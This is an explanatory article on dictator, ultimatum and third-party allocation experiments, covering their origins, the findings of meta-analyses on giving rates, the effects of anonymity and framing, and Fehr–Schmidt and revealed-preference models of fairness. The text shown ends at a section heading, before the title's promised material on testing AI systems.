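# Dictator games and third-party allocation experiments, and their use in testing AI systems

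## What are dictator games and third-party allocation games, and where did they come from?

A dictator game is an experiment in which one person decides alone how to divide a sum of money with someone else. In a third-party allocation game, one person divides money between two others and earns the same amount regardless of the split. Economists and psychologists use both to study what people think is fair and what they will give up for it. Both designs go back to classroom experiments that Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) reported in *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics*. More recently, researchers have given the same choices to language models, which are AI systems that are trained on text and answer written instructions.

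### The rules of the two games

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, receives a sum of money from the experimenter, called the endowment, and decides how much of it to give to the other player, the recipient. The recipient cannot refuse or respond. The share given is called the giving rate, so a dictator who gives $2 of $10 has a giving rate of 20%. Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998) point out in *Dictator game giving* that "game" is a slightly odd word for this, because only one person has a decision to make. A purely selfish dictator would be predicted to keep the whole endowment.

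Dictator games grew out of the ultimatum game, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced in 1982. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and a second player, the responder, accepts or refuses. The money is divided as proposed if the responder accepts, and otherwise both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money would accept any positive offer, since the alternative is zero. A selfish proposer who expects this would offer the smallest amount the rules allow.

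In practice, however, proposers in developed economies typically offer 40 to 50% of the sum, according to Cooper and Kagel's (2013) survey, *Other-Regarding Preferences*, and responders regularly turn down much smaller shares. Small sums don't fully explain this behavior. The survey describes an experiment in the Slovak Republic in which Slonim and Roth raised the stakes to as much as three months' average wages. Responders still refused 14% of the offers below half, compared with 26% at the lowest stakes.

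So why do proposers offer so much? They may think an even split is fair, or they may be afraid of a refusal, and the offer looks the same in both cases. Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991), in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, put the selfish proposer's problem into a formula. With a sum M to divide, the proposer picks the offer X that maximises

u(M − X) × F(X)

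where u is the value the proposer places on the money kept and F(X) is the proposer's own estimate of the chance that the responder accepts X. A higher offer lowers the first term and raises the second.

Suppose a proposer dividing $10 expects an offer of $1 to succeed 30% of the time and an offer of $4 to succeed 95% of the time. If u is the number of dollars, offering $1 earns $9 × 0.30 = $2.70 on average, while offering $4 earns $6 × 0.95 = $5.70, so even a proposer with no interest in fairness will offer $4. These numbers are invented, but Cooper and Kagel report that in actual experiments the offer that earns a proposer the most is around 40 to 45% of the sum, which is where most real offers lie.

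In a dictator game, the other player can't refuse, so F(X), the probability that an offer of X is accepted, is 1 for every offer, including zero. A selfish player would therefore offer nothing. If people still give, fear of rejection can't be the reason. They may care about fairness, but Hoffman and colleagues suspected that dictators also worry about what the experimenter will think of them.

Experimenters usually add three conditions to keep other motives out. The game is one-shot, meaning each pair plays only once, so the dictator can't give in the hope of a favour in a later round. Neither player learns who the other is, so nobody can thank or punish the dictator afterwards. The experimenters also use real money, because otherwise giving would cost the dictator nothing.

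A 1982 experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer, which Hoffman and colleagues recount, shows what can happen without anonymity. Pairs of people bargained face to face over $14. A random draw made one person in each pair the "controller", who would get $12 if the talks failed. All twelve pairs agreed to split the $14 evenly, so every controller accepted $7 when they could have taken $12. The controllers may have wanted to be fair, or they may have found it awkward to take $12 from someone sitting across the table.

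### The experiments of 1986

Standard economic theory assumed that a firm takes every legal chance of profit. Kahneman and colleagues wanted to know whether customers and workers would give up money to resist a firm that treated people unfairly. They began with an ultimatum game at the University of British Columbia. Each student marked in advance which shares of $10 they would accept, from $0.50 to $5 in steps of 50 cents, and then proposed a division to a different student. In each of three groups, more than half of the students would have refused $1.50. The groups' average offers ranged from $4.21 to $4.76, and between 63% and 81% of the students in each group offered an even split.

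With that many people ready to refuse, an even offer could simply be prudent. The next experiment, in a psychology class at Cornell University, removed the option to refuse. Each of 161 students divided $20 with an anonymous classmate, either keeping $18 and giving $2 or splitting the money evenly, and 122 (76%) chose the even split. According to List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, this was the first dictator game in experimental economics, although Kahneman and colleagues used the word "allocator" and never "dictator".

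The students heard about part two only after they had finished part one. Each was now to be matched with two others from the class. If one of these had split evenly (student E) and the other had taken the $18 (student U), the student deciding faced this choice:

- $5 for oneself, $5 for student E and nothing for student U; or
- $6 for oneself, nothing for student E and $6 for student U.

If the two others had made the same choice in part one, the student had no decision to make and received $6, while each of the others received $3.

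Sharing with the fair student cost a dollar and cut the total paid out from $12 to $10, but 74% chose to do it. Neither selfishness nor a wish to get the most money out of the experimenter explains this choice.

Students' choices in the two parts were related. Of the 122 who had split the $20 evenly, 107 (88%) gave up the dollar to share with student E, compared with 12 (31%) of the 39 who had kept $18. People who hold to a norm of equal division may also pay to uphold it between strangers, or students may have sided with whoever had behaved as they had. Because the first option paid E and left U with nothing, no one could reward the fair student without also punishing the unfair one, or the reverse. Kahneman and colleagues described the choice as doing both, but their design cannot show which mattered to the students.

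The experimenters also paid only eight pairs for part one and fifteen groups for part two, all drawn at random. Bolton and colleagues put the chance of payment at about 0.05, so the even split, which cost $8 on paper, cost only about 40 cents in expectation. Some students did go home with the money, so List goes too far in calling the choice hypothetical.

Kahneman and colleagues addressed this worry for part two. They gave the same choice to a class of 32 in Cornell's School of Industrial and Labor Relations, matched its members with students from the earlier class, and paid every one of them. Twenty-six (81%) gave up the dollar. They did not run a similar check for part one, so the doubt remains there. Bolton and colleagues cite work by Martin Sefton (1992) in which paying a random few produced substantively different results from paying everybody.

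The 76% does look high next to later experiments. Engelmann and Strobel (2007), in *Preferences over Income Distributions*, a survey of such games, think this is probably because students could choose only between an even split and a very uneven one, so a student who would have liked to give $5 could not. This is plausible, but a later experiment by Bolton and Zwick, described by Bolton and colleagues, suggests that it can't be the full explanation. First movers there divided $4, also choosing between an even split and one that favoured themselves. The second player could refuse, but refusing the uneven split cost the first mover nothing. In the last five of ten rounds, every first mover took the uneven split, even when it left the other player 20 cents. Those players were paid for all ten rounds. Playing ten rounds may itself make people less giving, so the two experiments are far from directly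 comparable, but the small chance of payment at Cornell seems at least as likely an explanation as the limited options.

### The standard form

In the 1986 results, even splits made up 76% of choices when recipients could not refuse and 63 to 81% when they could. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different menus at different universities, but on their own these results suggested that the right to refuse might hardly matter. They left open the possibility that proposers in ultimatum games were simply being fair.

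Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994) tested that idea in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*. They reasoned that if fairness alone explains the offers, offers should be the same whether or not the other side can refuse. They ran both games under matching conditions, sometimes for real money and sometimes not. According to Bolton and colleagues, dictators in the dictator game sat in room A and recipients in room B, and each person played once, with an anonymous partner. They read in their instructions that a sum had been "provisionally allocated" to the pair and that the person in room A could propose how much each would receive. The sum was $5 in the April and September sessions, which were run with and without pay, and $10 in a further paid session. Everyone also received a fee for turning up.

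When played for real money, the two games produced clearly different results. According to Cooper and Kagel, the most common offer was an even split in the ultimatum game and nothing in the dictator game. Much of the generosity in ultimatum games was therefore caution. But dictators still gave about 20% on average, according to Engelmann and Strobel's summary, with roughly a third giving nothing and roughly a fifth giving half. Neither pure selfishness nor a general rule of equal division describes this behaviour.

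Accounts of the data differ on the most common gift. Bolton and colleagues report that it was $3 in the $10 game, where 79% of dictators gave something, while Cooper and Kagel report that it was zero for the dictator game as a whole. Both can be right if zeros were more frequent in the $5 sessions.

The comparison of paid and unpaid play did much to make real payment a standard requirement. Dictators dividing imaginary money split it more equally than those dividing real money, which is another reason to be wary of the 76% figure. Forsythe and colleagues found that the results of both games replicated when players were paid, but that the ultimatum game results did not replicate without pay. Doubling the sum in the paid games made no substantial difference.

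Engelmann and Strobel call this version the classic dictator game. The dictator decides once how much of a fixed sum of real money to give to an unknown recipient, and can vary the gift in small increments. Later experimenters have mostly started from this version and changed one feature at a time.

### Three positions for the allocator

The second part of the Cornell experiment combined several decisions. A student choosing between E and U was dividing money with another person, deciding which of two people got anything, and deciding whether to give up a dollar to punish one of them. The student also knew how both had behaved. Engelmann and Strobel count this as an early three-player dictator game, but say that indirect reciprocity clearly influenced it, meaning that students treated others according to how those others had treated somebody else. Such choices are therefore weak evidence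 of which distribution of money a person prefers for its own sake.

Later researchers removed the dollar's difference in the chooser's own pay. This made the chooser a third-party allocator, someone who divides money between others and whose own payment does not depend on the division. Economists also call this person a spectator. In an experiment that Engelmann and Strobel published in 2004, for example, the person deciding had a fixed, middling income and chose among three ways of dividing money between a richer and a poorer participant. Since every option pays the allocator the same, self-interest gives them no reason to prefer one, and their choice shows their opinion more clearly than a dictator's gift does. However, a bored participant also loses no money by answering at random. Other experimenters have used third-party allocators to study whether people accept inequality more readily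 when it comes from work than when it comes from luck.

Third-party punishment keeps the cost and the knowledge of past behaviour: an observer pays to reduce the earnings of someone who treated another person unfairly. In later versions, the observer doesn't also have to reward someone. By the time of Henrich and Henrich's *Fairness Without Punishment*, researchers were running the designs side by side. *Fairness Without Punishment* reports separate dictator, ultimatum and third-party punishment games, played in two villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji and again with students at Emory University in Atlanta.

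The three positions differ mainly in what the decision does to the allocator's own pay:

| Position | What the allocator decides | Effect on the allocator's own pay | Purely selfish choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | How to divide a sum with a recipient | Falls by every dollar given | Keep everything |
| Third-party allocator | How to divide a sum between two other people | None | Any division will do |
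| Third-party punisher | Whether to reduce the earnings of someone who treated another person unfairly | Falls by the cost of punishing | Never punish |

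## How much do people give, and does it show generosity?

A purely selfish dictator would keep everything, but most dictators give something. Christoph Engel's *Dictator games: a meta study* (2011) pooled 616 treatments (versions of the game, each played by one group of people) and found that dictators gave away 28.35% of the money on average. Many economists have taken figures like this as evidence that people care how strangers fare, but small changes to the experiment can change the figure greatly, including some that should not matter to a person who simply wants the recipient to have more money.

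### What the average hides

Hardly anyone gives the mean share of 28%. Of Engel's dictators, 36.11% gave nothing, 16.74% gave exactly half and 5.44% gave everything. The remaining 42% or so must have given about 35% of the endowment on average to produce that mean, though this is approximate because not every study reported individual choices. Bilén, Dreber and Johannesson (2021), in *Are women more generous than men?*, later collected individual records from 53 papers and found a similar pattern. The mean was 28% among some 11,800 dictators paired with another person, and the choices clustered at nothing and at half.

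The average also blends very different experiments. Two treatments can produce different means by luck, because one happened to recruit kinder people, or because the treatments really do lead people to give different amounts. Meta-analysts separate the two by working out how much the results would vary from sampling luck alone, given the number of people in each treatment. The share of the variance that luck doesn't explain is

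τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

where τ² is the variance of the true means across treatments and σ² is the typical variance from sampling. In Engel's data this share was 97.1%. Had every experimenter recruited a hundred times as many people, the treatments would still have disagreed almost as much as they did.

The 28% is an average over the designs that researchers happened to pick, not an estimate of a single giving rate common to all the experiments. It would be lower if more researchers had picked designs that discourage giving.

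Zhang and Ortmann (2013), in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, replicated Engel's analysis using the same data and found it robust with one exception. Engel had reported that letting dictators take money from the recipient had no statistically significant effect on giving. Zhang and Ortmann traced this result to how Engel had coded the option, and found that it reduces giving by a statistically significant and economically meaningful amount.

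The second correction concerns how experimenters assign roles, because Engel had treated three different methods as the same game. In the standard version, half of the participants are dictators and the rest make no decisions. Some experimenters instead have everyone give to one person and receive from another, so everyone gets two payments. Others have everyone decide as a dictator and then draw lots to determine whose decisions count.

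Economists who recoded the 131 papers in 2022 found that people gave less on average when everybody both gave and received. Giving in that version also depended more on the transfer multiplier, the number by which the experimenter multiplies each dollar before the recipient gets it. The economists found weaker evidence that people also give less when the experimenter draws lots to choose which decisions count. That's odd, because a decision matters only if it is drawn, and in that case the dictator faces exactly the usual problem.

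The same recoding revealed 286 wrong standard errors among the 445 treatments in Engel's main regression. Most of Engel's conclusions held after the corrections. But the 97.1% figure depends on standard errors like these, so its decimal place isn't reliable.

### What makes people give more or less

In an ordinary anonymous game, the recipient doesn't know who the dictator is, but the experimenter does. Hoffman and colleagues used a double-blind design to hide the choice from the experimenter as well. Fourteen people in room A each took a plain envelope. Twelve envelopes held ten one-dollar bills and ten blank slips of paper, and the other two held twenty blank slips. Each person opened the envelope inside a large cardboard box at the back of the room and removed ten items in any mix of bills and slips, so every envelope went back equally thick. A fifteenth participant, acting as monitor,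 then took the envelopes to the recipients in room B. A recipient who found only paper couldn't tell whether a dictator had kept all the money or the envelope had never held any.

In Hoffman and colleagues' experiment, two-thirds of the 36 dictators who had money to give left nothing, only two left half, and one left $9. In Forsythe and colleagues' ordinary $10 game, only 21% left nothing.

Hoffman, McCabe and Smith followed this up in 1996 by removing the protections one at a time, as EconPort's *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behaviors in Dictator Games* explains. First they dropped the paid monitor and the envelopes that held no money. Next they let the experimenters see how much each dictator had left. In the last version, the dictator filled in a form and collected the money from the experimenter in person. Giving rose in the order they had predicted, but most pairs of versions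 did not differ significantly, so the evidence for the individual steps is much weaker than the evidence for the overall rise.

Bolton and colleagues tested directly whether the experimenter's presence affects giving and found no evidence that it does. After comparing their results with earlier ones, they concluded that differences in the written instructions better explained why some dictators give so much less than others. The double-blind game changed more than what the experimenter could see. It involved a box, a monitor and lengthy instructions about secrecy, any of which might suggest to dictators that keeping the money is normal in this game. People clearly give less when all these features are combined, but it's hard to say which of them is responsible.

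Ownership has a larger effect. In ordinary dictator games the money is a windfall, and wording such as "provisionally allocated" hardly makes it the dictator's own. In one version, Hoffman and colleagues gave the role of dictator to the highest scorers on a current-events quiz. These dictators gave significantly less than those who got the role at random, and their giving did not differ significantly from that of the double-blind dictators.

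In *Hardnose the Dictator*, Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom (2002) had dictators earn the money they could share. They note that around 40% of dictators in Hoffman, McCabe and Smith's anonymous game still shared windfall money. When their own dictators had earned the money and were completely anonymous, 95% gave nothing.

The amount at stake seems to matter less, at least for small sums, judging by Forsythe and colleagues' $5 and $10 games. Buchanan (2017), in *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera*, reports that 97% of Cherry and colleagues' dictators kept everything in a high-stakes version of the anonymous game with earned money. But 95% had kept everything at lower stakes, so there was almost no room for an increase.

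Bolton and colleagues found that people decide how much to give out of the total available in the whole session, not game by game. This may explain why Bolton and Zwick's first movers ended up always taking the uneven split. Over the last five rounds, each with $4 to divide, those splits left the other players $1.80, $1.40, $1.00, $0.60 and $0.20. That is $5 out of $20, or 25%, which is close to what dictators usually give. Players who thought about the session as a whole may have felt they had already given enough.

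Bolton and colleagues also found that dictators with several recipients showed little tendency to treat them equally. That would be odd if they wanted to reduce inequality. It makes more sense if they have a rough idea of how much a decent person gives away and care less about who gets it.

However, people do consider who the recipient is. In Bilén and colleagues' data, they gave an average of 48% to charities and 28% to other participants. Part of this difference may come from the design, because about 44% of the charity observations came from a single study in which people could give only all or nothing. But in *Taking games*, a meta-analysis of experiments in which dictators take money instead of giving it, Flage (2024) also found that people take less from charities than from ordinary recipients, and less from recipients who have earned their money.

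Gender differences are small. Women gave 2.3 percentage points more than men to another participant and 10.9 points more to a charity, or 8 points without the all-or-nothing study. The gap in giving to another participant varied between experiments, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points in the true difference. If the true differences follow a normal curve, men give more than women in about a quarter of settings. Bilén and colleagues calculated that the typical study of giving between participants had only a 9% chance of detecting a gap of 2.3 points. A single experiment that finds no difference is therefore very weak evidence that none exists, and a large difference in a single experiment is probably an overestimate.

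### Do people give because they care about the recipient?

Suppose a dictator gives $3 because she wants the recipient to have more money, or wants the two of them to end up more equal. In either case she is choosing between pairs of final payments, and economists have based several formulas for social preferences on this idea. Her choice should then depend on which available pair she likes best, and not on how the experimenter describes the pairs, who will hear about her choice, or whether she is also offered pairs she likes less.

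List tested the last of these. Both players received $5, and the dictator received another $5, any part of which could go to the recipient. In a second version, the dictator could also take $1 from the recipient. Someone who gives $1 in the first version ends up with $9 and leaves the recipient with $6, when they could have kept $10 and left the recipient with $5. Having turned down one extra dollar at the recipient's expense, they are unlikely to want two, which would give them $11 and leave the recipient with $4. The option to take may therefore attract people who gave nothing in the first version, but those who gave something would probably still give.

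The share of dictators who gave anything fell from 71% to 35%, and to 10% when List let them take up to $5.

| What the dictator could do | Number of dictators | Gave something | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | Gave $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | Gave $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | Took $2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, after both players had earned their money | 47 | 6% | Took $1.00 |

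The first group is small, but the drop is too large for that to explain it. Nicholas Bardsley had run a similar experiment slightly earlier, in which dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two, and also found that people became less willing to give. The pooled evidence shows the same effect after Zhang and Ortmann's correction.

List's explanation is that people infer what is expected of them from the available options. An authority figure has just handed the dictator some money and asked how much to share. If the dictator can only give, giving nothing is the greediest choice, but once taking is allowed, a dictator who gives nothing can still look fairly restrained.

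The last row of the table supports this reading. The options are the same as in the row above, but everyone had spent half an hour sorting mail to earn the money. Two-thirds of the dictators now neither gave nor took, and only 13 of 47 took money. Apparently most people think it's wrong to take someone's wages and don't think they owe a stranger part of their own.

Flage's meta-analysis of 39 experiments shows another effect of ownership. Dictators left recipients about 35.5% of the money when they decided how much to take and 27.5% when they decided how much to give. This doesn't contradict List's result, because List added a more selfish outcome to a giving game, and people moved towards it. Changing a giving game into a taking game makes keeping the money feel like taking it from somebody, so people keep less. Neither result would be expected if people considered only the final payments.

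Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber measured these expectations in *Identifying social norms using coordination games* (2013). They asked people who weren't playing a dictator game to rate how socially appropriate each possible choice in it was. Raters earned money for giving the same rating as most others, so they had a reason to report the common view rather than their own. They rated the same final division differently depending on how the dictator had arrived at it. For example, taking the recipient's money was rated less appropriate than declining to give. The ratings helped predict how dictators' choices would change between versions of the game.

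### Avoiding the choice

Norms can explain why the description matters, but people might still follow them out of real concern for others, sharing because it is the accepted way to treat others well. One test is to let people escape the norm in a way that does not help the recipient.

In *What you don't know won't hurt me*, Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) let dictators leave a $10 game with $9, in which case the recipient got nothing and never learned that there had been a game. About a third of them left. Someone who cared only about money would have kept the whole $10, and someone who cared about the recipient could have kept $9 and given away $1. By giving up the dollar to leave, a dictator makes sure that nobody is disappointed in them. In a second study, where the recipient would not have found out about the game even if the dictator had stayed, hardly anyone paid to leave.

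In *Sorting in Experiments with Application to Social Preferences* (2012), Edward Lazear, Ulrike Malmendier and Roberto Weber let people skip the game. Fewer people shared when they could opt out. Many who opted out would have shared if they had been made to play, and Lazear and colleagues call them reluctant sharers. Paying people to take part brought some of them back, but mostly those who shared the least. In an ordinary dictator game, where nobody can opt out, reluctant sharers look the same as people who are glad to give.

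Other people avoid finding out what their choice will do. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) used a game with two options. In the basic version, dictators could take $6 and leave the recipient $1, or take $5 and leave the recipient $5. Most chose $5 each. In another version, dictators still saw that one option paid them $6 and the other $5, but they didn't know which was better for the recipient. There was an even chance that the $6 option was better for both players, and dictators could find out for free by clicking a button.

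Many dictators did not click to find out whether giving up a dollar would help the recipient, and fewer ended up choosing the fair division. Someone willing to give up the dollar for the recipient's sake would presumably want to know. Other researchers repeated the experiment in 2009 under double-blind conditions and got the same result, so embarrassment in front of the experimenter is unlikely to be the reason. More likely, the dictators were protecting their opinion of themselves, since a person who takes $6 without knowing what happens to the recipient hasn't knowingly hurt anyone.

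In a third version, described in Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), two dictators decided for the same recipient, and the selfish outcome happened only if both chose it. Each dictator's choice therefore mattered only when the other chose selfishly, and then the trade-off was the same as in the basic game: one more dollar for the dictator or four more for the recipient. People who cared only about outcomes would have chosen the same way in both games, but dictators were much more likely to choose selfishly when they shared the responsibility.

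### What can be said for generosity

These experiments cast doubt on the idea that a gift of 28% measures altruism, but they don't show that dictators are selfish. A selfish person wouldn't pay a dollar to avoid disappointing a stranger. In List's experiment, dictators who had earned their money could take up to $5 from someone they would never meet, and 34 of the 47 took nothing. List emphasises that not everyone chose the most selfish option, whatever the options were. The disagreement is about why people give up money.

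Koch and Normann (2006), in *Giving in Dictator Games*, tested whether people give even when they can't be responding to anyone's opinion. They compared a standard double-blind game with one in which recipients weren't told where the money came from and didn't know they were part of an experiment. Dictators who give to meet the recipient's expectations should give less in the second game, where the recipient has none. Koch and Normann found no difference, and concluded that people who give in such settings do so for internal reasons.

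This seems to conflict with the exit experiment, where a third of the dictators paid to keep the recipient from learning about the game. But Koch and Normann started from a double-blind game, in which many people already give nothing, and these probably included most of those who give mainly to avoid looking bad. Both results make sense if some people in an ordinary dictator game give because others will know, and a smaller number would give anyway. That smaller group may be following a personal rule, however, and Koch and Normann's design can't distinguish this from affection for strangers.

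Participants may also simply do what they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth tested how large such effects could be by creating them on purpose. In eleven standard tasks, including a dictator game, they told some participants that the researchers expected them to choose more, or less, than they otherwise would. They estimated that ordinary demand effects probably shift responses by about 0.13 of a standard deviation on average. Giving rates have a standard deviation of around 25 percentage points in Bilén and colleagues' data, so an effect of that size would be about 3 points, too small to account for most of a 28% average.

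This is reassuring about hints in the instructions, but less so about List's complaint that the task itself is a hint. Someone who is given $10 and asked how much to pass on can guess what the experiment is about. Researchers can't measure the effect of that hint by adding a sentence about what they expect, because the hint is present in every version of the game.

The higher giving to charities is perhaps better evidence of concern for others. If dictators wanted only to do the accepted thing, they could give a charity the same share they give a fellow student, but they give considerably more. There may be a stronger norm about giving to charities, but it would be a norm about how much good the money will do, and following it would require people to pay attention to the recipient's situation.

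### Does giving in the laboratory predict giving elsewhere?

List asks why so many students send money to anonymous strangers in experiments when people so rarely do so outside them. One answer is that nobody asks them to. When a stranger needs help outside the laboratory, the situation usually makes clear what a decent person would do, and List accepts that people often do help in such cases, giving the example of an old lady crossing the street.

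In *Natural-field dictator game shows no altruistic giving*, Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer (2013) tried to recreate the dictator game in ordinary life. At bus stops in Las Vegas, a man on his way out of town gave a waiting stranger some casino chips while a second person working with the researchers stood nearby. None of the people who were unaware of the experiment shared any chips, but some of those who knew about it did.

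The bystander had no claim on the chips, though, and this may matter more than being outside a laboratory. In *Are all dictator game results artifacts?*, a discussion of the experiment on the forum LessWrong, one commenter suggested that the man should approach two people, hear both say they wanted the chips, and then give them all to one. The two would then be in the same position until the last moment, as they are in the laboratory. But this would also bring back social pressure, since they would be face to face and might meet again. It's difficult to make a field version both realistic and anonymous.

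Axel Franzen and Sonja Pointner (2013) tested whether people who give in the laboratory also behave well outside it. People first played a double-blind dictator game. Some weeks later, or two years later in a second study, they received a letter containing cash that appeared to have reached them by mistake. Those who had given money in the game returned the letter more often than those who had given nothing. This is a good test because the money was real and people had no reason to connect the letter with the experiment. But returning someone else's money is closer to honesty than to generosity, so the result suggests that the game reflects some general decency more than how much people give.

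Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez (2019) ran a more thorough test in *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, with more discouraging results. They had the same people play several games, gave them opportunities to help or donate outside the laboratory, and asked them about similar things they had done before. Choices in the games were poor predictors of both how people responded to those opportunities and what they reported having done in the past.

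Part of the trouble may be that one choice is a bad measurement of anybody. Whether someone helps a stranger on a given afternoon depends on their mood, whether they're in a hurry and a good deal else, and a single dictator game has its own noise. In statistics, noise on either side weakens the correlation that a researcher can observe:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the game × reliability of the field measure)

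Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects lasting differences between people. Low reliability can make a game look nearly useless even if it measures something real. As a hypothetical example, if the true correlation between two traits is 0.5 and each measure has a reliability of 0.3, the researcher will see a correlation of only 0.15.

Xinghua Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) tested this explanation in *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*. They tracked people's everyday helpful acts for fourteen days and had the same people play three games on seven occasions. Behavior in a single round was again only weakly related to a single act, but the games predicted everyday helping much better when they averaged over more rounds and more acts. A person's habit of giving in these games does seem to be related to how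 helpful they are in general, but detecting that relationship takes many choices, and most dictator experiments record only one from each person.

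## How are preferences worked out from the choices?

A dictator may split $10 evenly because they dislike having more than the other person, want to help whoever has least, or just follow a rule that half is the decent share. Experimenters tell these motives apart by changing the price of giving, usually with a transfer multiplier, because the motives then lead to different gifts. They also look for a formula that fits all of a person's choices, which they could use to predict what that person will do at a new price.

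### A formula for disliking inequality

The best-known formula dates from 1999, when Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed that some people will give up money to make payments more equal. With two players, the value a person places on an outcome is

own payoff − α × (amount one is behind) − β × (amount one is ahead)

A person can't have both less and more than the other player, so at least one of the two amounts is always zero. Alpha (α) measures how much the person minds having less, and beta (β) how much they mind having more. Both are zero for a selfish person. In larger groups, the assumption is that people compare themselves with each of the others but don't care about gaps between those others. Three-person experiments have since tested this assumption.

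Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so α is never smaller than β. They also kept β below 1, because someone with a β of 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar to be less far ahead. They set no upper limit on α. For example, a person with an α of 4 who has less than someone else would pay a dollar to destroy $1.25 of the other person's money.

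The formula makes a sharp prediction for the ordinary dictator game. When a dictator who is ahead hands over a dollar, they lose a dollar and the gap shrinks by two, since they have one less and the recipient has one more. The change in value is therefore

−1 + 2β

Giving a dollar lowers the dictator's utility if β is below 1/2 and raises it if β is above 1/2, by the same amount for every dollar up to the even split. After that, each dollar given costs a dollar and also puts the dictator further behind. A dictator with a β below 1/2 should therefore keep everything, and one with a β above 1/2 should give exactly half. Only a dictator with a β of exactly 1/2 is indifferent between all gifts from nothing to half.

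Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts that each dictator gives either nothing or half, but by their own count, about 60% of Forsythe and colleagues' dictators gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt had chosen plausible values of β to fit offers in ultimatum games: 0.6 for 40% of people, 0.25 for 30% and zero for the rest. With these values, 40% of dictators would give half and the others nothing, for an average gift of 20% of the money. That is close to the average that Forsythe and colleagues found, even though the model is wrong about most of the individual gifts.

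Fehr and Schmidt's remedy was to assume that each extra dollar of advantage bothers people more than the last. Suppose the loss from being d dollars ahead is d² ÷ 160 instead of β × d. A dictator with $100 would then give $30, because the thirtieth dollar given reduces the loss by about $1.03, but the thirty-first reduces it by only about 97 cents. This explains intermediate gifts, but perhaps too easily, because a suitable curve could explain almost any gift up to half.

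### Changing the price of giving

If a dictator with $100 gives g dollars and the transfer multiplier is m, the dictator keeps 100 − g and the recipient receives m × g. The two amounts are equal when

g = 100 ÷ (1 + m)

Each dollar given now narrows the gap by 1 + m dollars. A dictator who follows Fehr and Schmidt's original formula therefore gives this amount if β is above 1 ÷ (1 + m), and otherwise gives nothing. The table compares this dictator with one who wants the largest total payment and one who always passes on half.

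| Transfer multiplier | Dislikes inequality | β needed | Maximises the total | Follows a "half" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives $50, and both end with $50 | Above 1/2 | Indifferent | Gives $50 |
| 3 | Gives $25, and both end with $75 | Above 1/4 | Gives $100 | Gives $50 |
| 0.25 | Gives $80, and both end with $20 | Above 4/5 | Gives $0 | Gives $50 |

At a multiplier of 1, a gift of $50 is consistent with every column. When the multiplier is 3, the three people give $25, $100 and $50. The person who dislikes inequality gives less than before, although giving has become cheaper, because a smaller gift now makes the two amounts equal.

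A multiplier of 0.25 is a severe test of egalitarianism, since the dictator has to give up $80 for the recipient to get $20. Someone with a β of 0.6 would give $50, $25 and nothing in the three games, while someone with a β of 0.3 would give only in the second game. Experimenters can therefore narrow down a person's β by finding the price at which that person stops giving.

### Are people's choices consistent?

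A formula for someone's preferences is of little use if those preferences aren't stable. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, tested for stable preferences before fitting any formula. They asked 176 economics students to divide tokens with an anonymous recipient. The price of giving varied between decisions because a token could be worth three points to the student and one to the recipient, or the reverse. Each point was worth ten cents. Most students made eight decisions, and those in one session made eleven. The experimenters then picked one decision at random and carried it out.

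The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) is a rule economists use to check whether a set of choices could come from one stable ranking of the possible outcomes. For example, a hypothetical student has 40 tokens to divide between herself and a recipient. When each token is worth three points to her and one to the recipient, she passes 35, so she gets 15 points and the recipient gets 35. When each token is worth one point to her and three to the recipient, she passes only five, so she gets 35 points and the recipient gets 15.

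These choices contradict each other. In the first game she could have kept 12 tokens, giving herself 36 points and the recipient 28. That is better for both than 35 for her and 15 for the recipient, so her choice of 15 and 35 shows that she prefers that split to 35 and 15. In the second game she could have kept 28 tokens, for 28 and 36. That is better for both than 15 and 35, so her choice of 35 and 15 shows the opposite preference. No stable ranking in which more money is better for each person can produce both choices. GARP also rules out longer loops, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

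Only 18 of the 176 students contradicted themselves. For 14 of them, a tiny change in one choice would have removed the contradiction, and Andreoni and Miller judged only three students' contradictions to be serious. People choosing at random would usually fail the test. In Andreoni and Miller's simulation of 50,000 such people, 78% failed with eight decisions and 95% failed with eleven.

Price mattered in the expected direction. Students passed 37% of their tokens when a token was worth four times as much to the recipient as to themselves, and 8.5% when it was worth a quarter as much. Behind these averages were very different people, and 43% of the students fitted one of three simple patterns exactly:

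- 40 students (23%) always kept everything.
- 25 students (14%) always made the final payments equal.
- 11 students (6%) gave every token to whichever person it was worth more to.

The students who equalised payments chose like the person in the table who dislikes inequality, and those who allocated tokens to whichever person would get more money from them chose like the person who maximises the total. When Andreoni and Miller assigned each of the remaining students to the nearest pattern, 47% of the whole group were selfish or nearly so, 30% were closest to equalising and 22% were closest to maximising the total. The 25 strict equalisers equalised payments even when a token was worth only a third as much to the recipient, which requires a β above 3/4, higher than any value Fehr and Schmidt had assumed.

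Passing the test doesn't show why someone gives. A person who always gives away half their tokens, without considering what the recipient gets, also passes, because someone who wanted to maximise the product of the two payments would make the same choices. The equalisers' motive is also unclear. Andreoni and Miller's formula for them values an outcome by the smaller of the two payments, so it describes someone who wants to help whoever has least. In these games, someone who dislikes inequality would make the same choices, because equalising the payments also makes the smaller payment as large as possible.

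### Closing gaps or helping people

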